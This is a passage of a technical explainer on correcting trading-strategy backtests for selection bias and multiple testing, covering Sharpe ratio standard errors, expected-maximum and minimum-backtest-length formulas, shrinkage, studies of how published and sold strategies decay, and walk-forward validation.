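# Correcting Backtests of Predictive Models for Selection Bias and Multiple Testing

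## Backtests, Sharpe ratios and the basic ideas of testing

A backtest simulates how a prediction or trading rule would have performed on past data. Researchers and investment firms use backtests to choose among candidate rules, and the rule they choose tends to perform worse afterwards than it did in the simulation. This is partly because every measured score reflects both merit and luck, so the highest of many scores overstates its rule's merit on average. This error is called selection bias, and it grows with the number of candidates. Statisticians treat it as a case of multiple testing, in which a standard of evidence that suits one test lets through too many flukes when applied to a hundred.

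Most corrections for selection bias come from quantitative finance, where histories are short, returns are noisy and trying one more rule takes little effort. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, report that investors commonly cut the Sharpe ratio of a backtest, its usual score, by half. They call this a serious mistake, because the discount should be only moderate for a very strong result but heavy for a marginal one. Calculating the discount instead requires some definitions and one standard error.

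### From forecast to score

A predictive model can earn a return only when combined with a rule for trading on its forecasts. Suppose that each evening a model forecasts the next day's returns on a few hundred stocks. A position rule turns these forecasts into holdings, for example by buying the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and selling short the 10% with the lowest (selling borrowed shares, which profits if the price falls). Multiplying each holding by the stock's actual return the next day, adding up the results and subtracting trading costs gives one return per day. A performance measure then reduces the series of daily returns to a single number, the score.

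*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) uses LightGBM, a program that fits large sets of decision trees, to rank stocks every month. The portfolio is long one end of the ranking and short the other. Its 109 monthly returns from February 2016 to February 2025 give a Sharpe ratio of 2.73. According to the paper, this figure is for an equal-weight shadow portfolio, not for daily returns on deployed capital. The distinction matters because the same forecasts would produce different returns, and a different Sharpe ratio, under another position rule.

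Some strategies have no explicit forecast. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the example of crossing moving averages, in which the investor owns a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days exceeds its average over the last *n* days, with *m* smaller than *n*. The rule produces a position but no predicted price, so it can't be judged by forecast error. Even when a strategy has a forecasting equation, the researcher can also tune entry thresholds, position sizes and stop-losses. The tests in this field therefore use the return series, which reflects all of those choices.

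Data are in-sample if they played any part in designing or choosing the rule, and out-of-sample otherwise. A trial is one version of a model or rule that the researcher could have chosen because of its result. The number of trials grows faster than people expect. The course chapter *Backtesting and Validation* describes a researcher who tests a momentum rule (buy what has recently risen) with three lookback windows, three lengths of skipped recent history, two weightings, two rebalancing days and two holding periods. The chapter counts 36 versions, but these choices produce 72.

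### The Sharpe ratio and its units

The Sharpe ratio is the mean excess return divided by the standard deviation of returns. "Excess" means above the return on a nearly riskless asset such as a government note; a portfolio that finances its purchases with its short sales needs no such subtraction. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the sample mean and standard deviation of the returns per period, and $q$ is the number of periods in a year, then

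$$s = \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad SR = s\sqrt{q},$$

where $s$ is the per-period Sharpe ratio and $SR$ the annualised one. The square root appears because, for independent returns, the mean over a year is $q$ times the daily mean while the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{q}$ times the daily one. For daily data $q$ is 252, the usual number of trading days, and the multiplier is 15.9. A strategy that makes 0.05% a day with a daily standard deviation of 0.8% has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.0625 and an annualised one of 0.99.

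Multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to annualize it assumes that returns are independent from month to month. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that this method is correct only under very special circumstances. In Lo's sample of funds, it overstated the annual Sharpe ratio of one hedge fund by as much as 65% because each month's return was correlated with the next.

People quote Sharpe ratios in annual terms to compare strategies that trade at different speeds, but the formulas for the deflated Sharpe ratio and its relatives use the per-period ratio and the number of periods. Using the annualised ratio in these formulas is an easy mistake to make, and the resulting error is very large. For example, five years of daily data contain 1,260 returns, so a daily ratio of 0.063 multiplied by √1,260 gives a test statistic of 2.2, which is respectable but unremarkable.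 Using the equivalent annualised ratio of 1.0 instead gives 35. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) states its formula in daily units, and its hurdle after 545 trials and 139 test days is a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or 4.1 annualised. A strategy with an annualised ratio of 2 is well below this hurdle, since its daily ratio is 0.13, but a reader who compared the 2 with 0.26 would think it far above.

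### How precise a Sharpe ratio is

The true Sharpe ratio of a strategy is the one that an endless history would reveal. A backtest gives an estimate of it from a finite sample. When returns are independent and follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the per-period estimate, by Lo's formula as Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, restates it, is

$$\text{se}(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + s^2/2}{n}},$$

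with $n$ the number of returns. Daily Sharpe ratios are usually 0.1 or less, so the term $s^2/2$ is at most about 0.005 and can go. That leaves $1/\sqrt{n}$. To annualise, multiply by $\sqrt{q}$; and since $n$ equals $q$ times the number of years $y$, the $q$ cancels:

$$\text{se}(SR) \approx \frac{\sqrt{q}}{\sqrt{qy}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}.$$

Only the length of the history in years remains. Switching from monthly to daily data multiplies the number of observations by 21 and leaves the precision of the annualised ratio almost where it was, a point that Bailey and colleagues also make for a strategy without skill. (Skewed or fat-tailed returns change the standard error, and need a longer formula.)

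Pav (2022), in *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio*, computes a Sharpe ratio of 0.61 for the US stock market from 94 years of monthly returns beginning in 1927. The standard error is 0.10, which agrees with the approximation of one over the square root of 94, or 0.103. For the ten years from 2011 to 2020 alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 1.64, which is too wide to show whether the market's true ratio was mediocre or excellent.

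Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the estimate lies from zero. For a Sharpe ratio this is

$$t = s\sqrt{n} = SR\sqrt{y}.$$

Pav remarks that most practitioners seem unaware of this identity, though anyone can use it to check a claim in their head. An annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over five years has a standard error of 0.45 and a t-statistic of about 2.2. Its 95% interval is roughly 0.1 to 1.9. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs $(2/0.6)^2$, or about eleven, years of returns before its expected t-statistic reaches 2.

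Differences between strategies' scores have standard errors too, and a table that omits them can lead readers to rank strategies by noise. Pav compares the stock market with a portfolio that is long cheap stocks and short expensive ones. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.61 and 0.32, yet after 94 years the t-statistic of the difference is only 2.3. Model comparisons usually involve smaller differences and shorter histories. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), a study of what a quantum layer adds to a stock-ranking network, gives the difference in Sharpe ratio between the trained and frozen layers with a paired standard error, computed from the two return series over the same dates.

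### Testing one rule, then twenty

A significance test measures the evidence against a null hypothesis, here that the strategy's true mean excess return is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed. For the five-year strategy with a t-statistic of 2.2, the p-value is about 0.025. Testing at the 5% level means rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens when t is above roughly 2 or below roughly −2. Harvey and Liu count both directions because an investor can reverse a long-short strategy that reliably loses money.

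A p-value is calculated by assuming that the strategy is worthless, so a p-value of 0.025 does not mean that the strategy has a 2.5% chance of being worthless. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this misreading among five recurring errors in the use of Sharpe ratios. Another is neglecting power, the probability that a test detects real skill.

If the true Sharpe ratio is 0.6, the t-statistic after eleven years is 2 on average, but about half of all actual histories fall below that by chance. The test therefore has only about 50% power. By Pav's rule, a two-sided 5% test needs about $7.87/SR^2$ years of data to reach 80% power.

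| True annualised Sharpe ratio | Years until the average t-statistic is 2 | Years for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

Many backtests are shorter than the length given in the last column, so a failed test on five years of data is weak evidence against a modest strategy. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) describes the two mistakes as hiring an unskilled manager and passing over a skilled one, and finds that existing methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform.

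Now let a researcher test 20 rules at the 5% level, and suppose for simplicity that the tests are independent and that none of the rules has any skill. On average one rule passes. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

This is the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests. For a single test it was 5%. A researcher who shows only the rule that passed, with its p-value of 0.03 or 0.04, is reporting something that was more likely than not to happen by luck.

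Real batches may contain some skilled rules. Suppose that four of the 20 rules have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 and the history is eleven years long, so that the power is about one half. On average, the test then accepts two of the four skilled rules and 0.8 of the 16 worthless ones. The familywise error rate falls only to 56%, since there are still 16 chances of a false discovery. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted rules that are worthless, is about 25%, even though each rule was tested at the 5% level. (Dividing 0.8 by 2.8 gives 29%; the formal definition averages the share across batches and counts a batch with no acceptances as zero, which gives a slightly lower figure.)

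The choice between controlling the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate depends on how much harm a single mistake would do. Harvey and Liu compare familywise control to the standard for a space mission, where one failed part is a catastrophe. An asset manager who spreads money over fifty strategies can tolerate a few that don't work, and may prefer to limit the share of false discoveries, because a rule strict enough to exclude all of them also excludes many true ones.

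### Overfitting, selection and leakage

People often use "overfitting" for every cause of poor performance after a good backtest, but the word properly describes a model that has fitted the noise in its sample instead of a lasting pattern. A model with 50 coefficients fitted to 60 monthly returns will look excellent in-sample, even if the researcher ran only one trial. The remedy is to change that trial by using fewer parameters, penalizing them more strongly, or adding data.

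Selecting the best of many trials can inflate a backtest even when no parameters are fitted. Twenty rules that buy or sell on a coin toss have no parameters to overfit, but the best of them will still show a good Sharpe ratio, and how good depends on the number of rules tried. Bailey and colleagues call this "backtest overfitting", which has helped to blur the distinction between selection bias and overfitting, but they also show why the usual defences against overfitting miss it. The Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each extra parameter, assesses one specification at a time. If a check of this kind wrongly passes 5% of bad specifications, a researcher who tries 20 of them can expect one to pass, and the criterion does not account for the other 19 attempts.

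The two errors also compound. Novy-Marx studied strategies that combine several stock-picking signals, using random signals with no predictive power. Choosing the best $k$ of $n$ signals and combining them biased the results almost as much as choosing the single best of $n^k$. Combining the best two of 20 signals therefore inflates backtested performance almost as much as picking the single best of 400.

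Testing on fresh data removes selection bias if those data played no part in the choice, though the literature can seem to contradict itself on this. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) simulates a researcher who picks the best of many rules on pure noise and then scores the winner on a separate stretch of data. The winner's in-sample statistic rises with the number of rules tried, but its average size on the separate stretch stays near 0.80, exactly what noise gives, however many rules were tried. *VST* (2026) picks the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and warns that its holdout period, the data kept aside for a final check, does not protect against selection. Those 20 had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 on the development data and a median of 0.71 on the holdout. If the development data alone decided the choice, the 0.71 is free of selection bias and the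 warning is too severe. The warning is right if anyone changed the method or the set of portfolios after seeing holdout results, because the holdout then became part of the search.

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction. For example, a rule leaks if it trades at this morning's price using an average that includes today's closing price. In the code on Pav's slides, the line that builds a momentum feature shifts the data back by one month, with the comment "don't forget the lag!!". Omitting that shift can make a worthless feature look profitable on the first attempt, even with hardly any parameters. A longer history does not help. Luck averages out over the years, but a leaked advantage recurs in every period of the simulation, so its t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of years. Correcting for the number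 of trials will not catch leakage, and the only defence is to check what information was available on each date.

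## Why the best of many trials looks skilled

A rule without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its backtest will almost always show a different value. With one year of data, the standard error of the annualised Sharpe ratio is about 1, so roughly one such rule in six shows a ratio above 1, and one in 44 shows a ratio above 2. A researcher who runs a hundred independent trials of such rules and keeps the best has a 90% chance of getting a ratio above 2.

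### The expected maximum

Suppose that $N$ independent trials have no skill and that their t-statistics $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ follow the standard normal distribution. With exactly one year of data these are also the annualised Sharpe ratios, because $t = SR\sqrt{y}$. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the probability that one such statistic falls below $x$. The largest falls below $x$ only if all of them do, so

$$P(\max\nolimits_N \le x) = \Phi(x)^N.$$

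Computing the exact mean of this distribution takes numerical integration. For large $N$, however, the distribution approaches the shape of a Gumbel distribution, which has distribution function $G(u) = \exp(-e^{-u})$ and mean $\gamma \approx 0.5772$, the Euler–Mascheroni constant. We still need to find a location $a$ and a scale $b$ such that $(\max_N - a)/b$ is approximately Gumbel.

Matching the two distributions at two points is enough. Let $a$ be the level that a single trial exceeds with probability $1/N$. The chance that all $N$ trials stay below it is $(1 - 1/N)^N \approx e^{-1}$, which equals $G(0)$. Let $a + b$ be the level that a single trial exceeds with probability $1/(Ne)$, where $e$ is 2.718. The chance that all trials stay below that is about $\exp(-e^{-1})$, which equals $G(1)$. The mean of the maximum is then $a + \gamma b$, or

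$$E[\max\nolimits_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,x_1 + \gamma\,x_2, \qquad x_1 = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N), \quad x_2 = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/(Ne)).$$

Bailey and colleagues prove this formula. For ten trials, the two quantiles are 1.28 and 1.79, and weighting them by 0.42 and 0.58 gives 1.57. The exact value is 1.54, so the approximation is already good for ten trials.

There is also an upper bound that anyone can work out on a pocket calculator. For any positive $t$,

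$$e^{tE[\max_N]} \le E\!\left[e^{t\max_N}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N} E\!\left[e^{tZ_i}\right] = N e^{t^2/2},$$

so $E[\max_N] \le (\ln N)/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$.

For a history of $y$ years the standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is $1/\sqrt{y}$ instead of 1, and the expected maximum shrinks in proportion:

| Independent trials | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | Upper bound, 1 year |
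|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 4.29 |

The first few trials inflate the expected best score the most. Going from one trial to ten raises it from zero to 1.57, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. A researcher who has tried only a few versions must therefore already make a substantial correction, and one who can't remember whether they ran 800 trials or 1,200 can correct the score almost as well as if they knew the exact count.

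The expected maximum is an average, so the best score often exceeds it. The best of 100 worthless trials scores above 2.53 in about 44% of searches and above 3.28 in 5%. A score slightly above the table's figure is therefore weak evidence of skill.

The table also assumes that the trials are independent and that their scores differ only through sampling error. If the trials' Sharpe ratios have a different standard deviation, it replaces $1/\sqrt{y}$ as the multiplier. If the trials are correlated, luck raises the best score less than it would among the same number of independent trials. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices from a random walk and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which would have been significant at the 1% level in a test that ignored the search.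 For 8,800 independent trials the formula gives 1.92. About 100 independent trials would produce a best score of 1.27 on average. That number is plausible for rules that share most of their trading days, though a single random series isn't enough to estimate it precisely. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes an online version of the experiment. In its standard example, the winning rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the random prices used for the search and −0.18 on fresh ones.

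### Minimum backtest length

Turning the formula round gives the history at which a search without skill would reach a chosen Sharpe ratio $SR^*$ on average. Bailey and colleagues call this the minimum backtest length, in years:

$$\text{MinBTL} \approx \left(\frac{E[\max_N]}{SR^*}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{(SR^*)^2}.$$

With a target of 1, the limit for five years of data is 45 independent trials, because their expected maximum in one year is 2.24, and the square of that is 5.0. With two years of data, the limit is seven trials. The 72 versions of the momentum rule in the previous section would need 5.8 years of data if they were independent. For 45 trials, the simpler bound gives 7.6 years, about 50% more than the formula.

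A researcher who stays within these limits still has a substantial chance of finding a spurious result. With 45 trials on five years of data, the best worthless rule has an average Sharpe ratio of 1 and about a 44% chance of reaching 1 or more. To hold that chance to 5%, the researcher could run only four independent trials. Bailey and colleagues overstate the danger when they write that anyone who exceeds 45 trials is "almost guaranteed" to find a spurious ratio of 1, because the chance does not reach 95% until about 235 trials. They do add that the minimum length is a necessary but not sufficient condition.

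The calculation requires $N$, which sellers of strategies rarely disclose. Bailey and colleagues compare this omission to an old mailing fraud. A swindler tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. He then drops the half that received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, one in 1,024 of the original recipients has seen ten correct forecasts in a row. That person cannot tell from the letters alone whether the sender can predict the market.

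### When the winner goes on to lose money

If returns have no memory, a trader who chooses a worthless rule should expect to lose only the trading fees. Bailey and colleagues simulated random walks of 1,000 steps and selected the walk with the best first half. The winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 1.7 in the first half and on zero in the second. When they changed the simulation in two separate ways, the winners' second-half performance turned negative each time.

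One change was to shift every path so that its mean return over all 1,000 steps was the same number $\mu$. If a share $\delta$ of the steps is in-sample, the two parts must satisfy

$$\delta\,\mu_{\text{in}} + (1-\delta)\,\mu_{\text{out}} = \mu.$$

With equal halves and $\mu = 0$, this makes $\mu_{\text{out}} = -\mu_{\text{in}}$, so the path with the best first half must have the worst second half. Markets don't fix the total this way, but a researcher can do so by accident, for example by subtracting each strategy's whole-history mean before splitting the data.

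The other change is closer to how markets might behave. Let $m_\tau$ be a strategy's cumulative profit after $\tau$ steps, and let it drift back towards a long-run level $\mu$:

$$m_\tau = (1-\varphi)\mu + \varphi\, m_{\tau-1} + \sigma\varepsilon_\tau,$$

where $\varepsilon_\tau$ is random noise and $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1. Over the next $k$ steps the expected change in profit is $(1-\varphi^k)(\mu - m_\tau)$, which is negative whenever profit stands above its long-run level. That is exactly where a strategy tends to stand when it has just won a contest for past profit. With $\varphi = 0.995$, the value in the simulation, half of the excess disappears in 138 steps and 92% of it in 500. The authors call this a compensation effect, and suggest crowded trades, economic cycles and bursting bubbles as causes.

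Bailey and colleagues conclude in their abstract that overfitting "under memory effects" leads to losses, and that this may help to explain why so many quantitative funds fail. They cite the serial correlation in most hedge funds' returns as evidence, but their model produces losses only if gains tend to reverse. When returns are positively correlated from month to month, like those of the fund whose annual Sharpe ratio Lo found overstated by 65%, a recent winner tends to keep winning for a while. In the largest relevant sample, portfolios built on 97 published predictors of stock returns, McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* also found that a portfolio's return over the last month, or the last twelve, positively predicts its next return. Selection can therefore make later returns negative when gains tend to reverse, but zero is the better default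 estimate for a winner without skill.

### When some trials have real skill

Few researchers test only worthless rules. Suppose that the true Sharpe ratios of the trials vary around zero with variance $A$, and that each estimate adds an independent error with variance $B$, which is $1/y$ for a history of $y$ years. The observed scores then have variance $A + B$. If both parts are normal, the average true ratio among trials with an observed score of $x$ is

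$$E[\text{true} \mid x] = \frac{A}{A+B}\,x.$$

The fraction is the slope of a regression of true ratios on observed ones, which is their covariance, $A$, divided by the variance of the observed ones, $A + B$. If true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the history is five years long, then $A = 0.09$, $B = 0.2$ and the fraction is 0.09/0.29, or 31%. A winner with an observed Sharpe ratio of 1.5 then has an expected true ratio of 0.47.

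| Standard deviation of true Sharpe ratios | Share kept, 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 71% | 83% |

The number of trials does not appear in the formula. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, refer to this as the "immunity" of Bayes' rule to selection: once the score is known, it makes no difference whether the trial came first or fortieth. The number of trials matters because it raises the winning score. In the five-year example, the best of 100 trials scores 1.36 on average and has a true ratio of 0.42. The best of 1,000 scores 1.75 and has a true ratio of 0.54. The longer search found a better rule and also overstated it by more. (This holds only if the later ideas are as good as the earlier ones, and most people try their best ideas first.)

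To estimate $A$, a researcher can subtract $1/y$ from the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. If little or nothing is left, the scores vary about as much as they would by luck alone, and the correction removes almost all of the winner's lead. If the trials' average isn't zero, the winner's estimated Sharpe ratio shrinks towards that average.

The constant fraction comes from assuming that true ratios are normally distributed. If most trials are worthless and a few are very good, a middling score probably belongs to a worthless trial and a very high one to a good trial, so the share of the score to keep rises with the score. This is why Harvey and Liu object to cutting every Sharpe ratio by half.

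### What happened to published predictors

Field studies compare a strategy's performance in the backtest with its performance afterward. The decline they measure comes partly from selection bias and partly from competition by investors who copy the strategy, trading costs that the backtest left out, and changes in the market.

McLean and Pontiff separate some of these by comparing returns across three periods. They take 97 predictors from 80 academic studies, and for each one they buy the fifth of stocks that the predictor favours and sell short the opposite fifth. These portfolios earned 0.58% a month during the original studies' sample periods, which average 27 years. Compared with that, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, a gap of nearly five years on average, and 58% lower after publication. The full effect of selection bias should appear as soon as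 the sample ends, whereas most investors learn of a predictor only when the study is published. Because some traders read working papers before then, McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias and the remaining 32 percentage points as a lower limit on the effect of publication.

Several of their checks support the competition explanation. The decline after publication is still 53% when the regression controls for everything that affected all predictors in the same month, such as falling trading costs. Trading volume in the affected stocks rises after publication, and returns fall less where stocks are illiquid or risky to bet against. Returns did not fall at all in the first twelve months after the sample ended, which is hard to explain by selection alone. Predictors with higher t-statistics declined more, but that fits both explanations, because a higher t-statistic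 reflects more luck on average and also attracts more money.

Chen and Zimmermann argue that selection accounts for even less than 26%. They point out that this estimate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so on its own it is compatible with anything from no bias to 46%. For a sharper estimate, they use the size of published t-statistics. Of the 207 predictors they rebuilt, 74 have a t-statistic above 4, and a researcher testing worthless ideas would need about 16,000 attempts to find one that high. They then fit a model in which each idea's t-statistic is its true value plus standard normal noise, and journals publish only ideas with a t-statistic above 2. The model fits the observed t-statistics best when the true values have a standard deviation of about three standard errors. This is the shrinkage formula with $A = 9$ and $B = 1$, so the average published return is overstated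 by only 10%. Their calculations using estimates from three separate research teams give 10% to 15%.

The model assumes that no selection happens before a t-statistic reaches the journal. If the researcher tried several ways of constructing the same predictor and reported the best, the noise was already biased upwards, and the 10% estimate leaves out that bias. Still, the 26% decline is an upper limit on the total bias, and data mining without any theory also finds predictors that last. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) filters 29,000 accounting-based strategies for t-statistics above 2 in either direction and finds that the survivors earn about as much after the sample period as published predictors do. If all the candidates were worthless, the survivors' returns would not have persisted.

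The 10% does not carry over to a typical backtest, which has a much shorter history. With 27 years of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is 0.19, and the spread in true ratios is about three times that, or 0.58. A researcher who observed the same predictors for only five years would have to shrink the winner's ratio by 37%. Chen and Zimmermann also warn that attempts to forecast the stock market as a whole, as opposed to differences between stocks, replicate poorly and probably suffer from much more bias.

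They attribute the further decline long after the sample, which leaves about half of the original return, to real changes in expected returns. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* shows how hard it is to divide the loss among its causes. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much predictors' Sharpe ratios fell, and the fall grows by five percentage points with each later year of publication. Either more competition or more intensive searching by researchers who had used up the obvious ideas would produce that trend.

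### What happened to strategies on sale

The falls are larger for the rule-based strategies that banks sell to investors on the strength of backtests. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 such strategies with their live records and found a median fall in the Sharpe ratio of 73%. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtest and 0.31 live, for products of 15 investment banks between 2005 and 2015. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). Only 18 strategies did better live than in their backtests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. The median fall is 62% if only the three years on either side of launch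 are compared, which keeps the 2008 crash from dominating the result.

Chance could explain most of the 65 negative live records. A live record of 4.6 years has a standard error of 0.47, so even if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about a quarter would show a loss, compared with the 30% observed. Noise in the live records is a much less plausible explanation for the drop in the median. Selection alone could produce that drop if the banks tried enough candidates. In the shrinkage model, if candidates have no skill on average, a winner that scores 1.20 over 10.7 years and keeps only 26% of that score must be the best of about 1,500 independent candidates. An automated search could easily try that many, but the number is high enough to suggest that costs and changed markets account for part of the drop. The study does not measure their share.

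The most complex strategies lost 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. More settings allow more trials, but they also add parameters to fit within each trial, and fitting causes a separate loss. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculate that loss for a single trial. Their model forecasts returns as a weighted sum of signals, with weights estimated by regression. The estimated weights differ from the true ones by an error that depends on the noise in the sample. The backtest contains the same noise, so trading on the error earns a profit there that disappears on new data. In a simulation of commodity futures with many assets and signals, a strategy fitted to ten years of data keeps only about 30% of its backtested Sharpe ratio on new data. The usual remedies for overfitting,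 such as fewer signals or a longer history, raise that share.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) separates out changes in the market using a larger and more recent sample of 1,726 strategies that ten institutions sold between 2009 and 2025. The data come from the asset manager that employs Liu. With every strategy scaled to a volatility of 10%, the average return fell from 4.1% in the year before launch to 1.0% in the year after, and the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10. All returns exclude trading costs, so costs cannot explain the drop. Selection could, because the institutions chose which strategies to launch, and the data leave out those they rejected.

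Each extra percentage point of return before launch went with only 0.137 points more afterwards. Noise could produce a slope this low even if nobody tuned the backtests. One-year Sharpe ratios have an error variance of about 1, so the shrinkage formula gives about the same slope if true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.4. The fall in the average is better evidence of tuning, because noise should largely cancel over so many strategies unless the decision to launch favoured lucky ones.

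Liu's own explanation is that whole types of strategy had been doing well before launch. Subtracting the average return of similar strategies cuts the decline from 3.1 points to 1.3 and the slope from 0.137 to 0.034, though the comparison is rough because returns relative to peers are not scaled to 10% volatility. Strategies launched after the weakest years for their type improved by 0.8 points on average, while those launched after the strongest years declined by about 4.5. This resembles a compensation effect, but the regressions do not confirm it. The strength of the preceding year has no clear effect on the unadjusted decline, and its coefficient is positive in the regression relative to peers. Liu interprets the positive coefficient as a larger decline, but he defines the decline as live return minus earlier return, so a positive coefficient means a smaller decline.

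Liu's proposed discount is also larger than his evidence supports. It takes five percentage points off the expected return for each standard deviation by which the preceding year was better than usual, which turns a 12% backtest into a forecast of −5.9% in his example. If the measure is roughly normal, the weakest and strongest fifths of launch years are almost three standard deviations apart, so a gap of about five points between them supports a deduction closer to two points per standard deviation. He finds no sign that strategies launched in crowded years declined more on average.

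None of these studies records how many trials lay behind each backtest. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) does, because its 888 algorithms came from Quantopian, an online platform where users wrote and backtested their own strategies. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in performance over the following months. A share this low can arise without selection, because some of the algorithms had only about six months of later data. With five-year backtests, six months of later returns and true Sharpe ratios with a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected share is 1.3% even without selection. The paper also found that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest. This bears more directly on selection, although some of the gap could come from fitting, since users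 who kept testing may also have built more complicated strategies.

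## Choosing how to split the history: walk-forward and combinatorial validation

The best check on a backtest is a few years of later returns. A researcher who has to decide now can't wait for them, so they have to test the model on part of the existing history instead. The test data should come after the training data, because in practice the model will be applied to data from after its training period. But histories are short, and researchers want as much data as possible for both training and testing.

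### Walk-forward validation

Walk-forward validation simulates retraining a model at regular intervals and trading on it in between. Suppose a researcher has daily data from 2015 to 2024 and a model that forecasts each stock's return over the next 20 trading days. The return the model tries to forecast is called the label.

1. Train the model on 2015 to 2019, leaving a gap by dropping the last 20 trading days of 2019. When 2020 began, nobody yet knew the labels for those days.
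2. Freeze the model, trade on its forecasts through 2020 and record the daily returns.
3. Roll forward one year and test on 2021. An expanding window now trains on 2015 to 2020, and a rolling window of fixed length trains on 2016 to 2020. Both again leave the 20-day gap.
4. Continue until 2024, join the five years of test returns and compute one Sharpe ratio from the joined series.

An expanding window gives the later models more data. A rolling window drops data from old market conditions, which helps if those conditions no longer apply. Either way, the joined returns come from five different fits, so their Sharpe ratio measures the training and retraining procedure, not any single model.

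Graziano (2026), in *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure*, applied a rolling version to the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola. In prices from 2013 to 2018, he found a weighted difference between the two log prices that tended to return to its average, with half of any deviation disappearing in about 32 trading days. The strategy opens a position when the deviation is unusually large and closes it when the deviation has shrunk enough. Graziano tried 901 policies, each a pair of thresholds for opening and closing. In each fold (one round of training and testing), he selected the policy with the best Sharpe ratio over two years and tested it on the following year.

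| Training years | Test year | Opening and closing thresholds (standard deviations) | Trades | Test Sharpe ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 2020 | 1.30 and 0.65 | 12 | 2.14 | $13,794 |
| 2019–2020 | 2021 | 2.15 and 0.35 | 1 | −0.07 | −$391 |
| 2020–2021 | 2022 | 2.00 and 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | −$2,796 |

The joined returns have a Sharpe ratio of 0.64, which Graziano counts as evidence of positive, though not consistent, performance outside the calibration sample. The evidence for even positive performance is weak. With three years of returns, the Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.58 and a t-statistic of 1.1, and all the profit came from 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused large price swings.

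The walk-forward test also didn't evaluate the policy that Graziano went on to use, because no fold had selected it. That policy, with thresholds of 2.15 and 0.50, had the best Sharpe ratio (0.67) over 2018 to 2023, which includes all three test years. Without the pandemic months, its ratio drops to 0.28. Its deflated Sharpe ratio, which compares the policy's Sharpe ratio with the best expected from 901 worthless policies, is 0.42, well below a common pass mark of 0.95.

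Only the data from 2023 onwards were untouched. In that period the policy made one trade, which never reached its closing threshold and lost about $28,000, for a Sharpe ratio of −1.19. Graziano then re-estimated the weight on Coca-Cola with the new data, and it changed from 1.66 to −0.24. The relationship between the two shares had probably broken down, though one trade is too little to prove it. No way of splitting the earlier data could have revealed a change that happened later.

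### What strict time order costs

In the ten-year example, the first model trains on half the history and the tests cover the other half. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no scheme can do better on both counts without training on the future. Let the history have $T$ days. Let $\alpha$ be the share of them in the smallest training set and $\beta$ the share that the tests cover. If the first test day is day $p$, the model tested on that day can train on at most the $p-1$ days before it. All the test days lie among the remaining $T-p+1$. Therefore

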